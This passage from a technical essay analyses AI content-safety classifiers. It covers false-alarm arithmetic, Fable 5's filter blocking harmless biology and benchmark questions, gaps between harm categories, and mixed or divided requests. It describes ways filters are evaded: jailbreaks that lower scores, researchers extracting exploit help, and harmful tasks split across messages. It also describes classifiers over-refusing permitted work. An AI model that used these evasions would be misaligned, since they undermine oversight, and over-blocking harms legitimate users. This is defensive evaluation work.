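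Comparing a classifier with the model it came from removes some of these differences. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) did this for Llama Guard 4 and the general model Llama 4 Scout, using the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard 4 did worse on every part of the test when it used its own list of hazards, and prompting didn't raise its performance to Scout's level. Safety training can apparently tie a model to one set of definitions. But Scout is much larger, so size may account for part of the gap.

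The instructions given to a classifier can also affect its score. Artificial Analysis gave some classifiers only the message, because their policy is built in, and wrote a new policy for others. The policy it wrote for ShieldGemma covers more than the four kinds of harm the model is advertised as detecting. This was a reasonable way to test all the classifiers on the same prompts, but a low score for ShieldGemma could come from the classifier itself or from the broader policy.

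### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To find out whether separate detectors catch more, researchers would need to keep all of this fixed and vary only whether the categories share weights. They could choose ten categories of harm, write one definition of each, and label one large set of messages for all ten. Starting from the same pretrained model, they would then train two systems:

- a multi-label classifier that learns all ten categories together and gives ten scores
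- a bank of ten detectors, each of which reads the same messages but learns only whether they belong to its own category

Both systems would get the same examples and produce ten scores, so a difference in recall couldn't come from better data or more thresholds. In practice, a developer might give the pathogen detector extra examples from virologists. For a fair test, the multi-label classifier would have to get those too.

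Ten full-sized detectors together use ten times as much computing power as one classifier, which complicates the comparison. The researchers could add a second set of ten detectors, each about a tenth of the size. If the full-sized set beat the multi-label classifier and the smaller set lost to it, the full-sized set's advantage would probably come from the extra computing power.

To test whether specialised detectors catch more than a single classifier, evaluators would set the thresholds so that both systems had the same false-positive rate in each category, say 0.1%, and then compare their recall. At that rate, 100,000 harmless messages would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to measure the rate fairly well. The harmless messages should include plenty of ordinary virology and security work, because a detector that flags everything technical would otherwise look good.

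The harmful test messages should come from different writers and models than the training data, and each category needs enough of them to measure recall precisely. With 100 in a category, as in BELLS-O, a measured recall of 95% is compatible with a true recall of about 89% to 98%. Researchers would need about 430 harmful messages in each category for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 95% recall, or somewhat fewer if the two systems tend to miss the same messages.

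Repeating the training with different amounts of data for one rare danger, such as 300, 3,000 and 30,000 pathogen requests, would be the most informative test. If general signs of bad intent carry over between categories, the multi-label classifier should be well ahead at 300, and its lead should shrink as the specialised detector gets more examples. If common harms crowd out rare ones, the specialised detector should be ahead, particularly when the multi-label model is small. Both effects could be real, and a developer would then need to know how many good examples it has of each danger before deciding which ones should get their own detector.

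## How false alarms add up

A system with several detectors usually blocks a message if any one of them flags it, so each added detector can block harmless messages that the others would have allowed. These false alarms can add up to a problem even if every detector is good. If ten teams each build a detector that flags only one in 1,000 harmless messages, the combined system could block nearly ten in 1,000.

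### From ten small rates to one total

Suppose a developer runs *n* detectors over the same harmless traffic and finds that their false-positive rates are $f_1, f_2, \ldots, f_n$. The bank blocks everything that its worst detector flags, so its overall rate *F* can't be lower than the largest single rate. Adding up all the detectors' false alarms counts some messages more than once but leaves none out, so *F* can't be higher than the sum:

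$$\max_i f_i \le F \le \sum_i f_i$$

Where *F* falls between these limits depends on how often the detectors flag the same harmless messages. If their mistakes are independent, a harmless message has to pass each detector in turn, and

$$F = 1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_n)$$

For ten detectors with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each, this gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 0.996%. The last column below gives the rate each detector can have if the total must stay at 0.05%, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's cascade for weapons questions flagged.

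| The ten detectors' mistakes | Blocked, per 100,000 harmless messages | Combined rate | Allowance per detector for a 0.05% total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall on the same messages | 100 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Are independent | 996 | 0.996% | 0.005% |
| Never overlap | 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.005% |

If the detectors make mistakes independently, their combined false-alarm rate is only slightly below the sum of their individual rates. Any given pair would both flag only one harmless message in a million, so overlaps reduce the total by about 4 messages in every 100,000. The combined rate is much lower than the sum only if detectors tend to flag the same harmless messages, and detectors for different topics probably don't. The harmless messages that look most like requests for a pathogen are about biology, while those that look most like requests for malware are about code. The main exception is style, since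 a harmless message that tells the model to ignore its instructions might set off several detectors at once.

An allowance of 0.005%, or one false alarm per 20,000 harmless messages, is hard to check. To be 95% confident that a detector met it, a developer would have to run about 60,000 harmless messages through the detector without a single false alarm. Published tests are often far smaller. Anthropic tested its nuclear weapons classifier on hundreds of artificial cases that it generated from a US nuclear agency's example prompts, and reported a detection rate of 94.8% and zero false positives. The classifier got 96.2% of the cases right, which implies that only about a quarter of them were harmless. If there were 400 cases, about 100 were harmless, and zero false alarms in 100 messages is compatible with a true rate as high as 3%.

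The developer can divide the total unequally. Under the cost rule for thresholds, a pathogen detector should be allowed more false alarms than an insult detector, so the developer might give it 0.03% and the other nine detectors about 0.002% each.

False alarms also add up in a single multi-label classifier if it blocks whenever any of its ten scores crosses a cut-off. GLiGuard's false alarms rose this way when its designers counted every category as grounds for a flag. A binary classifier avoids this because it has only one rate to set. But a developer can also run all ten separate classifiers over one set of harmless messages and adjust their thresholds together until the total false-alarm rate is 0.05%. The designs can then be compared by how much harm they catch at that rate, and I know of no reason in the arithmetic to expect either to catch more.

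A developer could also cut false alarms by flagging a message only when at least two detectors fire. With ten independent detectors, each with a 0.1% false alarm rate, only about 0.0045% of harmless messages would be flagged. But a plainly worded request for a pathogen might set off only the biology detector, so this rule would let through requests the detectors are meant to catch.

### What the extra alarms buy

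Correct detections can also add up when more than one detector covers the same harmful messages. Suppose a cyberattack detector and a violence detector each catch 80% of requests for code that would make a hospital's drug pumps deliver an overdose. If both miss the same requests, the pair still catches 80%. If their misses are independent, only 4% of requests get past both, so the pair catches 96%. If they never miss the same request, the pair catches 100%.

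The second detector also adds false alarms, so the developer should compare it with lowering the first detector's threshold enough to add the same number. For example, lowering the cyberattack detector's threshold that far might raise its recall from 80% to 88%. Adding the second detector instead would raise recall more if the two detectors' misses are independent, but wouldn't raise it at all if they coincide.

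Only one detector is relevant to most harmful requests. A violence detector doesn't help catch a request for someone's stolen medical records, but it can still block harmless messages from any user. With ten detectors, false alarms therefore accumulate across all traffic, while recall improves only for requests that fall under more than one detector's subject.

A higher false-positive rate is acceptable in an extra detector if it doesn't block anything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses to have Claude judge each conversation just after it responds. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and how high a priority it should be for human review. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger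 classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they aren't strictly recall. But the method has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified, which is the benefit that adding a detector that misses different cases should bring. A false-positive rate of 1% would be very high for a filter that refused requests, but here the user already has the answer, so a false positive mostly wastes reviewers' time.

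### When almost every alarm is false

Even a total false-positive rate of 0.05% produces mostly false alarms if the harm is rare enough. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a filter with that rate and 95% recall catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests in every 10 million. It also flags about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, so only 95 of its roughly 5,095 alarms, or about 2%, are real.

In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*,

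$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{b \cdot r}{b \cdot r + (1-b) \cdot f}$$

Better recall hardly changes the result. Even if a filter caught all 100 harmful requests, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.001%, or one harmless request in 100,000. If the 0.05% rate applied to each of ten independent detectors instead of the whole bank, there would be about 50,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in roughly 530 would be real.

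Whether it is acceptable for only 2% of alarms to be correct depends on what happens after an alarm. The filter in the example refuses about 53 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 53 times as bad as a false alarm. For a request that could help someone spread a pathogen, it almost certainly is. But a single alarm would be a terrible reason to close someone's account, because 98% of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong.

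A cascade helps because the requests that reach its final judge have a higher base rate of harm. If the screen passes on 5% of harmless requests and 95% of harmful ones, the base rate rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 5,300.

### False alarms on purpose

Some false alarms are deliberate because the safety margin covers requests that are probably harmless. The margin allows for ordinary mistakes, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve.

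Suppose that dangerous requests score at least 0.5, and that a jailbreak lowers any request's score by 0.2. A dangerous request that would have scored 0.6 now scores 0.4, so it gets past a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 but not one with a cut-off of 0.3. At the lower cut-off, the jailbreak only lets through requests that would have scored between 0.3 and 0.5, which are probably harmless. But the lower cut-off also blocks requests in that range from everyone who doesn't use the jailbreak.

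Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5 partly because the underlying model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so a missed harmful request could do more damage. Anthropic also wanted to release the model's other abilities widely without waiting for more precise classifiers. At launch, the margin covered almost all of biology. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a better biology classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

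Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. In its own tests, Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It concluded that the technique had reached borderline behaviour inside the margin but nothing uniquely dangerous, which would mean the margin had worked as intended. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

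It isn't always clear whether a published false-positive figure includes the margin. In its framework for judging jailbreaks, Anthropic counts any genuinely benign prompt that a classifier blocks as a false positive, so a wider margin means more false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 instead describes false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Under that definition, a harmless request blocked inside the margin might not count as a false positive, so a developer could truthfully report fewer false positives while blocking more harmless requests. A user whose question about antibiotics goes to a weaker model is affected the same way under either definition.

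### A rate per session is not a rate per exchange

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported early data showing that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Next to the 0.05% refusal rate of its weapons cascade, a figure of nearly 5% looks about a hundred times worse. But a session can contain many exchanges, and each one is another chance for a flag, so the rates add up over a conversation much as they do over a bank of detectors:

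| Exchanges in a session | Sessions with a flag, if 0.05% of exchanges get one | Rate per exchange that would affect 5% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 5% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.05% |

With 100 exchanges per session, the two published figures would describe about the same rate. The table assumes that flags are independent, which they aren't, because someone who asks one question about cell biology will often ask another. If the flags all fell in a few sessions, the rate per exchange could be much higher than the rate in the last column. Nobody can convert one figure into the other without knowing the length of each session and the number of flags in it.

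The figures also measure different events. A fallback might be a correct detection, a deliberate block inside the safety margin or an error, so 5% is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm. Fable 5's classifiers also covered far more subjects than the cascade with the 0.05% figure, which screened only for weapons questions.

An average over sessions can also hide people for whom the filter fails nearly every time. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation. He wrote that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session on his account, including one where he had typed only "hello". He reported that the model had no files or tool results to read when this happened. The cause is unclear,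 but an error that recurs on one account does not fit a model in which each message has an independent 0.05% chance of error.

Other users filed similar reports about benign messages. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) reported that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task and that the over-blocking had become a running joke. Anthropic's head of product management for research, Dianne Na Penn, had acknowledged to Fortune (2026) on launch day that the filter would initially block some benign requests. Complaints reveal kinds of failure that an average hides, but they can't show how often false alarms occur, because hardly anyone reports a session that went well.

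### Testing the filter with textbook questions

In June 2026, a pseudonymous tester put 120 multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 and published the results as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The questions were the first 15 in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard benchmark of academic knowledge. Each question ran in its own session with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. Opus 4.8, tested the same way, answered all 120 questions.

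| Subject | Questions Fable 5's filter blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |
| All | 43 of 120 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how long the body takes to restore phosphocreatine after hard exercise. Each block produced an error instead of an answer from Opus 4.8, and the tester warned that one such error could halt a larger automated task.

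The overall rate of 36% mostly reflects the choice of subjects. Testing only mathematics would have given a rate of 0%, and testing only school biology would have given 100%. The filter blocked school biology more often than virology, but this is weak evidence of a real difference, because a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a tenth of the time if the true rates were equal. The 45 tests in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics produced no false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% in those subjects.

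The test was run before Anthropic changed its cybersecurity and biology classifiers, so it describes the earlier filter. Most of the biology blocks were probably intentional, because Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology as a safety margin, though the tester treated them as errors by a classifier presumably aimed at virology. Even so, the blocked questions were harmless, and the user didn't get Fable 5's answers to them.

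### Larger measurements

Professional evaluators ran into the same filter with far more questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch, collected their results from the days before Anthropic suspended the model:

| Evaluation | What the filter did |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests | Sent about 8% of tasks to Opus 4.8, mostly science questions |
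| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many subjects | Refused 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | Refused about 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Refused nearly 100% |

Vals AI's scores show most clearly how uneven the refusals were. The company scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. That drop comes from questions that the filter refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the filter must have refused at least 37.6% of the set. Someone who looked only at the overall index would have concluded that the filter barely affected users.

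These results support the small test on biology but not on computer security, where Vals AI found refusals close to 100% and the small test found none. The most likely explanation is that textbook questions about security differ from the practical tasks that Anthropic designed the cybersecurity classifier to catch. The classifier is supposed to stop some of those tasks, so the refusals can't all count as false alarms. Benchmarks are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because they contain far more hard science than most people's conversations.

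The main model's own refusals explain very little of this. For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic tested several models without their production classifiers on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in seven languages:

| Harmless requests refused by the model itself | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |

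Fable 5.1 acts as one more detector alongside the classifiers, and a user gets its answer only if both the model and the classifiers let the request through. The safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt also cause a few more refusals. The 0% figure is therefore not the rate at which harmless requests to Fable 5.1 are turned away.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's classifiers separately on real cybersecurity traffic that a language model had judged purely defensive. They blocked significantly less of it than Fable 5's classifiers had, but more than Opus 5's. On a set of harmful cybersecurity examples, their recall reached the top of the scale, so the drop in false alarms doesn't seem to have come simply from raising the threshold. For biology, Fable 5.1 launched with the safeguards Fable 5 had by then, including the August revision that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

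### What the clustering says about the two designs

Fable 5's false alarms were overwhelmingly about science and security, and a philosophy student might never have seen one. This is one advantage of filtering each danger separately. Anthropic could make the biology margin wide enough to cover a whole school subject without affecting questions about econometrics, and could later narrow it without loosening the cybersecurity filter. If it had used a single score for all harm and lowered the threshold out of caution about pathogens, it would have flagged more borderline messages on every subject.

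A multi-label classifier with its own threshold for each category could have confined the damage equally well, and even a binary classifier could have done nearly as well with suitable training data.

A bank of separate detectors makes errors easier to trace only if the developer reports which detector caused each block. In Agents' Last Exam, the notice that accompanied a switch attributed flagged science questions to "cybersecurity or biology", so the evaluators couldn't tell which detector had flagged them. The pseudonymous tester found the cluster by sorting questions by subject, which works on any filter, including a single classifier.

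## Harm that no category covers

Splitting a filter into separate detectors for each type of danger keeps most false alarms within a few subjects, but no detector covers harm outside them. Suppose a developer runs detectors for weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and self-harm. A request for help organising a dogfight could pass all four, because none of them was trained to detect cruelty to animals. Cruelty to animals is then an unlisted harm, one that isn't in the developer's taxonomy.

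A filter can also miss harm that falls between two categories when the team responsible for each expects the other to cover it. For example, a user might request a fake customer-support script that gets people to reveal the recovery phrases of their cryptocurrency wallets. The cybersecurity team might leave this to the fraud team because it involves no malware, while the fraud team might leave it to the cybersecurity team because the aim is to break into an account.

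Finally, there are untrained harms, which are in the taxonomy but not in the training data. For example, a cybersecurity policy might forbid attacks on railway signals while all the training data is about websites.

A single classifier has no borders between categories, so someone labelling the wallet script for it only has to decide whether the script is harmful. With separate detectors, the script can be labelled a "no" example for both cyberattacks and fraud, so both detectors learn to let it through. However, if the developer builds the single classifier's training set by pooling the two teams' harmful examples, the script won't be there, because neither team collected it. A single classifier can then miss this kind of harm as easily as a bank of separate detectors can.

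A single classifier can catch an unlisted harm if it generalises well enough from the harms it has seen. It can also learn from harmful examples that nobody has sorted into categories. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a classifier with a single safe-or-unsafe output, and some of its unsafe training examples have no category label. A detector for one category couldn't use those examples until someone had labelled them.

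A multi-label classifier can still miss a harm on the border between categories if no single category score reaches the cut-off. Mozilla.ai's page *OpenAI Moderation*, for example, describes software that uses the highest of the model's 13 category scores as the overall score. Training for precise categories can make such misses more likely. Mistral trained *Shieldstral* to answer "no" when a text contained a different harm from the one in the question, so it may miss a border harm unless a question covers it.

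### What Anthropic's cyber classifiers leave out

In July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed account of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. It sorts requests into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Intended action |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, hiding from security software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
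| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, reverse-engineering malware | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders, or that could do a great deal of harm, even though some of them have legitimate uses. Defenders regularly practise hiding from security software, for instance, but Anthropic blocks help with it because real attacks so often involve it. Whether a high-risk dual-use request is legitimate depends mostly on who is asking and whether they have permission, which the text of the request may not show.

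Requests to find software flaws fall into a high-risk or a low-risk tier, depending on what other models can do. If another company releases a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, the same request to find it could move from high-risk to low-risk.

Anthropic also lists activities that overlap with cybersecurity but are out of scope for these classifiers:

- fraud and scams, including social engineering (manipulating people) without malware or another cyber context
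- modifying games and cheating in them
- solving captchas, scraping websites, evading bot detection and automating purchases
- general financial or cryptocurrency crime, including stealing from wallets

Of these, Anthropic writes, "some are blocked by separate classifiers, and some are not considered harmful". It doesn't specify which are which.

Anthropic probably doesn't consider modifying a game harmful, and it presumably does consider stealing from wallets harmful. If every activity on the list belongs to one of the two groups, another classifier must block wallet theft. But none of the classifiers Anthropic described at Fable 5's launch was for fraud or financial crime, so an outsider can't tell which classifier would block it, how strict that classifier is or how much it catches. Anthropic also may not have meant the two groups to cover the whole list, and may rely on the main model's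 training or on later monitoring for the rest.

The borders themselves are hard to locate. A program that copies wallet keys from an infected computer is malware, so it belongs in the prohibited tier. A script that talks the owner into revealing the same keys looks like a scam or wallet theft, both of which are out of scope. A fake login page that collects passwords involves no malware, but stealing passwords is on the list of high-risk dual uses, so it could reasonably fall on either side. (A captcha solver, which is out of scope alone, could also become part of an attack that isn't.)

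Outsiders can test some of this through the API, which returns a category when one of Fable 5's classifiers blocks a request. If the request for the wallet script were blocked under the cyber category, the classifier would be catching more than its published scope suggests. If Fable 5 wrote a usable script, the classifiers would have a gap for at least that wording. A refusal by the main model would show nothing about the classifiers.

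Even the list of prohibited uses describes only what Anthropic intends to cover. It includes sabotage of medical devices, for example, but an outsider can't tell how many training examples, if any, involve it. The list could therefore include a harm that the classifier was never trained on.

### Three lists of harms

Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that each dataset and classifier defines its own harm categories. The number of categories is a poor guide to coverage. OpenAI's 13 categories cover only six subjects because most are narrower versions of another; three, for example, cover self-harm. Llama Guard has 14, which Meta's *llama guard 4 12b* describes as a standard list from the industry group MLCommons plus one addition, Code Interpreter Abuse. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* (November 2025) lists 22.

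The table compares how the lists handle some harms. Parentheses mark a broader category that would probably have to cover the harm.

| Harm | OpenAI (13) | Llama Guard (14) | NVIDIA (22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Harassment, plus a threatening version | No clear place | Harassment, Threat |
| Fraud | (Illicit) | (Non-Violent Crimes) | Fraud/Deception |
| Malware | (Illicit) | (Non-Violent Crimes), Code Interpreter Abuse | Malware |
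| Biological weapons | (Illicit/violent) | Indiscriminate Weapons | (Guns and Illegal Weapons) |
| False voting information | No clear place | Elections | Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy |
| Defamation | No clear place | Defamation | No clear place |
| Copyright violations | No clear place | Intellectual Property | Copyright/Trademark/Plagiarism |
| Cruelty to animals | (Violence) | (Violent Crimes) | (Violence) |

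Categories for false information can be narrow. The Elections category in Meta's *Llama Guard 3* covers incorrect information about electoral systems and processes, such as when and where to vote. That includes a fake notice that polling stations close at noon but not an invented story that a candidate took bribes, though the story might count as defamation. NVIDIA's category is broad enough to cover both examples, while OpenAI's list has no obvious place for either.

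Llama Guard includes cruelty to animals in Violent Crimes, but *SingGuard* (2026) makes it one of the eight main divisions of its taxonomy. A developer who trains one detector per category would have to collect examples of animal cruelty to cover SingGuard's list, but could build a violence detector for any of the lists in the table entirely from examples of people hurting people.

Categories in the same list can overlap. In *Description of S14*, a user called cieske asked Meta to explain Llama Guard's Code Interpreter Abuse category. One of Meta's examples was a script that sends phishing emails, which trick people into giving away information or money. But phishing is also fraud, which would normally belong under Non-Violent Crimes. Llama Guard can flag the script as unsafe under either category, but the overlap becomes a problem if a developer has a separate detector for each category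 or ignores violations in one of them.

Developers extend their lists when they notice something missing. In August 2026, Singh and colleagues described an NVIDIA classifier whose default list has 24 categories, including the new categories Economic Harm and Other. Economic Harm includes financial fraud, market manipulation and predatory lending, which the list they started from didn't explicitly include. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* includes a category for child-labour exploitation, which has no direct match in NVIDIA's older Aegis taxonomy. The paper also leaves out the details of one of its categories, so even a published list may be incomplete.

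A longer list of categories can come with much better detection. OpenAI's older, text-only moderation model has fewer categories than the current one. In tests by Kang and colleagues, recall on cybersecurity was 0.4% for the older model and 46.9% for the current one, but recall on finance rose only from 0% to 9.1%. The current model is also built on GPT-4o, so the longer list may explain only part of the improvement.

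A classifier can also miss harm that one of its categories covers. Llama Guard 4 has a privacy category, but it caught only 3.4% of examples that broke rules drawn from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, while Llama Guard 2 caught 60.2%. The newer model's training data may lack such cases, or Meta may define privacy more narrowly than the law does, and adding a category wouldn't help in either case.

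### Leaving a category out on purpose

Developers can estimate how a classifier handles unlisted harm by leaving a known harm out of its training data and testing it on that harm, but they rarely publish such tests. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that the developers of Llama Guard and several image classifiers used the same fixed list of harms to train and evaluate each one, so the results don't show what happens when the list changes.

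Islam and Surdeanu (2026) ran one of the clearest tests in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. They trained a small classifier to judge only whether a prompt was safe, once on all of WildGuard's training data and once without any examples from four randomly chosen topics.

| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
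| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

For three of the topics, training on other harms was enough, which is good evidence that a single classifier can catch harm it wasn't trained to find. Copyright is the exception, probably because a request for the full text of a novel contains no threats, mentions of weapons or signs of bad intent. If the copyright test prompts were all harmful, an F1 of 62.2 would mean the classifier caught only about 45% of them, down from 77%.

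The test probably makes unlisted harm look easier to detect than it is. When the team removed disinformation from the training data, it left in a closely related topic, misinformation that causes material harm. The underlying language model had probably also read a lot about violence and fraud before the team trained it as a classifier. A new kind of harm might have no closely related topics in the training data and might never have been written about online. A stricter test would remove whole groups of related topics from the training data.

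Even when a model recognises an unlisted harm, it may put it in the wrong category. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed half the categories from the lists given to several models, then asked whether each harmful item fitted any that remained. General models tended to force the harm into an existing category. On the team's own text data, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 17.1 at recognising that nothing fitted, and GPT-4o-mini had 31.7. Newer general models may do better. The team's own 7-billion-parameter classifier scored 56.9. The team trained it by randomly removing categories from its list and rewarding it for detecting that the right one was missing and suggesting a suitable name.

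A filter that blocks every category of harm can still work if it puts a harmful request in the wrong category. But if it sends cybersecurity requests to a weaker model and blocks weapons requests, the same mistake could change what the user receives.

Image classifiers show a similar weakness. *SafeVision* (2025) tested several models on eight categories absent from its training data, including gambling, bullying and cults. Each model received written rules and four text examples. The two existing specialised classifiers did poorly, while SafeVision did about as well as general models. Its training included varied questions and answers about images, which may have kept it from relying on a fixed set of categories.

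The evidence about categories with few training examples is less direct, because *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) studied three main models trained to refuse harmful requests, not classifiers. In categories that made up less than 5% of the training data, the models gave harmful answers 29.7% of the time, compared with 16.5% in the others. Training in stages reduced these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%, but the rate in the rare categories was still about 1.7 times as high. The rare categories may also have been harder to begin with.

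### Closing the gaps

The most direct remedy for harm that is unlisted or on the border between categories is to run a single classifier for any kind of harm alongside the specialised ones. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* did something similar with Shieldstral, asking it ten questions about each Bluesky post. Nine were about specific harms and the last was about anything else unsafe. A post passed only if all ten scores were below 0.5. The tenth question increases the number of runs by about 11%.

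A catch-all's main drawback is probably false alarms, because a vague definition of harm can match many harmless messages. NVIDIA's list includes three very broad categories: Needs Caution, Illegal Activity and Immoral/Unethical. Mozilla.ai's *Nemotron Content Safety* reports that the 22-category model flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 67% of those in OR-Bench, another test with harmless prompts that look harmful. Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.8% and 12.6% on the same tests, according to *Llama Guard*. The models differ in many other ways, so these figures don't prove that the broad categories are responsible. Since the list is part of NVIDIA's prompt, a developer could check by deleting those three categories and rerunning the tests.

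Developers also have to decide what a catch-all flag should do. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), the dataset behind NVIDIA's lists, annotators gave 3,840 of 29,048 examples a majority label of Needs Caution. The team counted these as safe when training its permissive classifier. Counting them as unsafe would have increased the number of unsafe examples by about 26%. If the catch-all is the only flag raised, there is also no category to guide the choice between blocking the request and switching to a weaker model. Sending the conversation for review avoids both problems, but the user may already have the answer before anyone reviews it.

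If a classifier reads its policy as part of its input, adding a written rule may be enough to cover an unlisted harm once someone has noticed it. *CourtGuard* (2026) replaced a general safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism and reached 90% accuracy without retraining. Vandalism is a familiar idea, though, so the result may not extend to unfamiliar harms.

A developer can cover harm on the border between two categories by deliberately making the categories overlap. The wallet script would then be a "yes" example for both cyberattacks and fraud, and either detector could catch it. This causes some extra false alarms, and the developer needs a rule for what to do when both detectors fire but would trigger different actions.

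Someone still has to find the borders between categories. A taxonomy with *n* categories has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 78 for OpenAI's list, 91 for Llama Guard's and 231 for NVIDIA's. Most pairs, such as defamation and self-harm, rarely border each other. For those that do, the developer can assign one person to decide which detector covers what, keep a set of test requests from the border and run them whenever either detector changes. This takes staff time, and that person needs authority over both detectors' teams. Anthropic's out-of-scope list identifies several borders of its cyber classifiers. If Anthropic also published which classifier, if any, covers the other side of each border, outsiders could check whether the two leave a gap.

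Hold-out tests require one extra training run for each category or group that the developer leaves out, which takes little compute for a small classifier but a lot for a large one. A developer with a separate detector for each category can do a rough version without any training, for example by switching off the fraud detector and counting how many fraud requests the others still catch. The result may be too pessimistic, because the other detectors may have learned to ignore fraud from training examples labeled "no", and they couldn't have learned to ignore a harm that nobody had thought of in this way.

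## Harm spread over several parts

A filter can miss harm even when its taxonomy covers every subject in a request. In a compositional request, each part looks acceptable alone, but the combination is harmful. Some are mixed requests, where a single message combines subjects that different detectors cover. Others are divided tasks, where a user spreads the parts over many messages, conversations or accounts.

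A classifier's input contains the whole of a mixed request, so the difficulty is combining the results of several detectors into one verdict. When a task is divided, a classifier can't judge it correctly unless its input includes enough of the parts.

### Requests that mix categories

Suppose a user pastes in a list of a clinic's cancer patients and asks for a letter offering them a discount on a herbal cure. A medical misinformation detector scores the request 0.6, because many legal supplement advertisements sound similar. A privacy detector also scores it 0.6, because clinics often write to their patients. If both detectors have a threshold of 0.8, the request passes, although using patient records to sell a fake cure is worse than either score indicates.

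A bank that blocks when any detector reaches 0.8 is using only the highest score. The developer could instead treat the scores as independent probabilities. Each detector leaves a 0.4 chance that the request is acceptable on its subject, so the chance that the request breaks at least one rule is

$$1 - (1 - 0.6)(1 - 0.6) = 1 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.84$$

That is above 0.8, so the filter would flag the letter. Here is how three combining rules treat different sets of scores:

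| Rule | Two scores of 0.6 | Scores of 0.9 and 0.05 | Ten scores of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.150 |
| Average | 0.600 | 0.475 | 0.150 |
| Independent probabilities | 0.840 | 0.905 | 0.803 |

Averaging works badly for separate dangers because low scores from some detectors pull down a high score from another. It suited Anthropic's weapons cascade because the probe and the judge were both scoring the same danger. Treating the scores as independent can instead make the combined score too high. In the last column, all ten detectors give the message low scores, but the combined score is high enough to flag it.

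The independence assumption usually fails because the detectors score the same text, and their uncertainty often has the same source. Here, both scores depend on who is writing. The letter would break both rules if it came from a fraudster, and neither if it came from a doctor inviting patients to a trial of a plant-based drug. The chance that the request breaks at least one rule is therefore 0.6, the same as each score. From the scores alone, even if they were accurate probabilities, the developer could conclude only that this chance is between 0.6 and 1.

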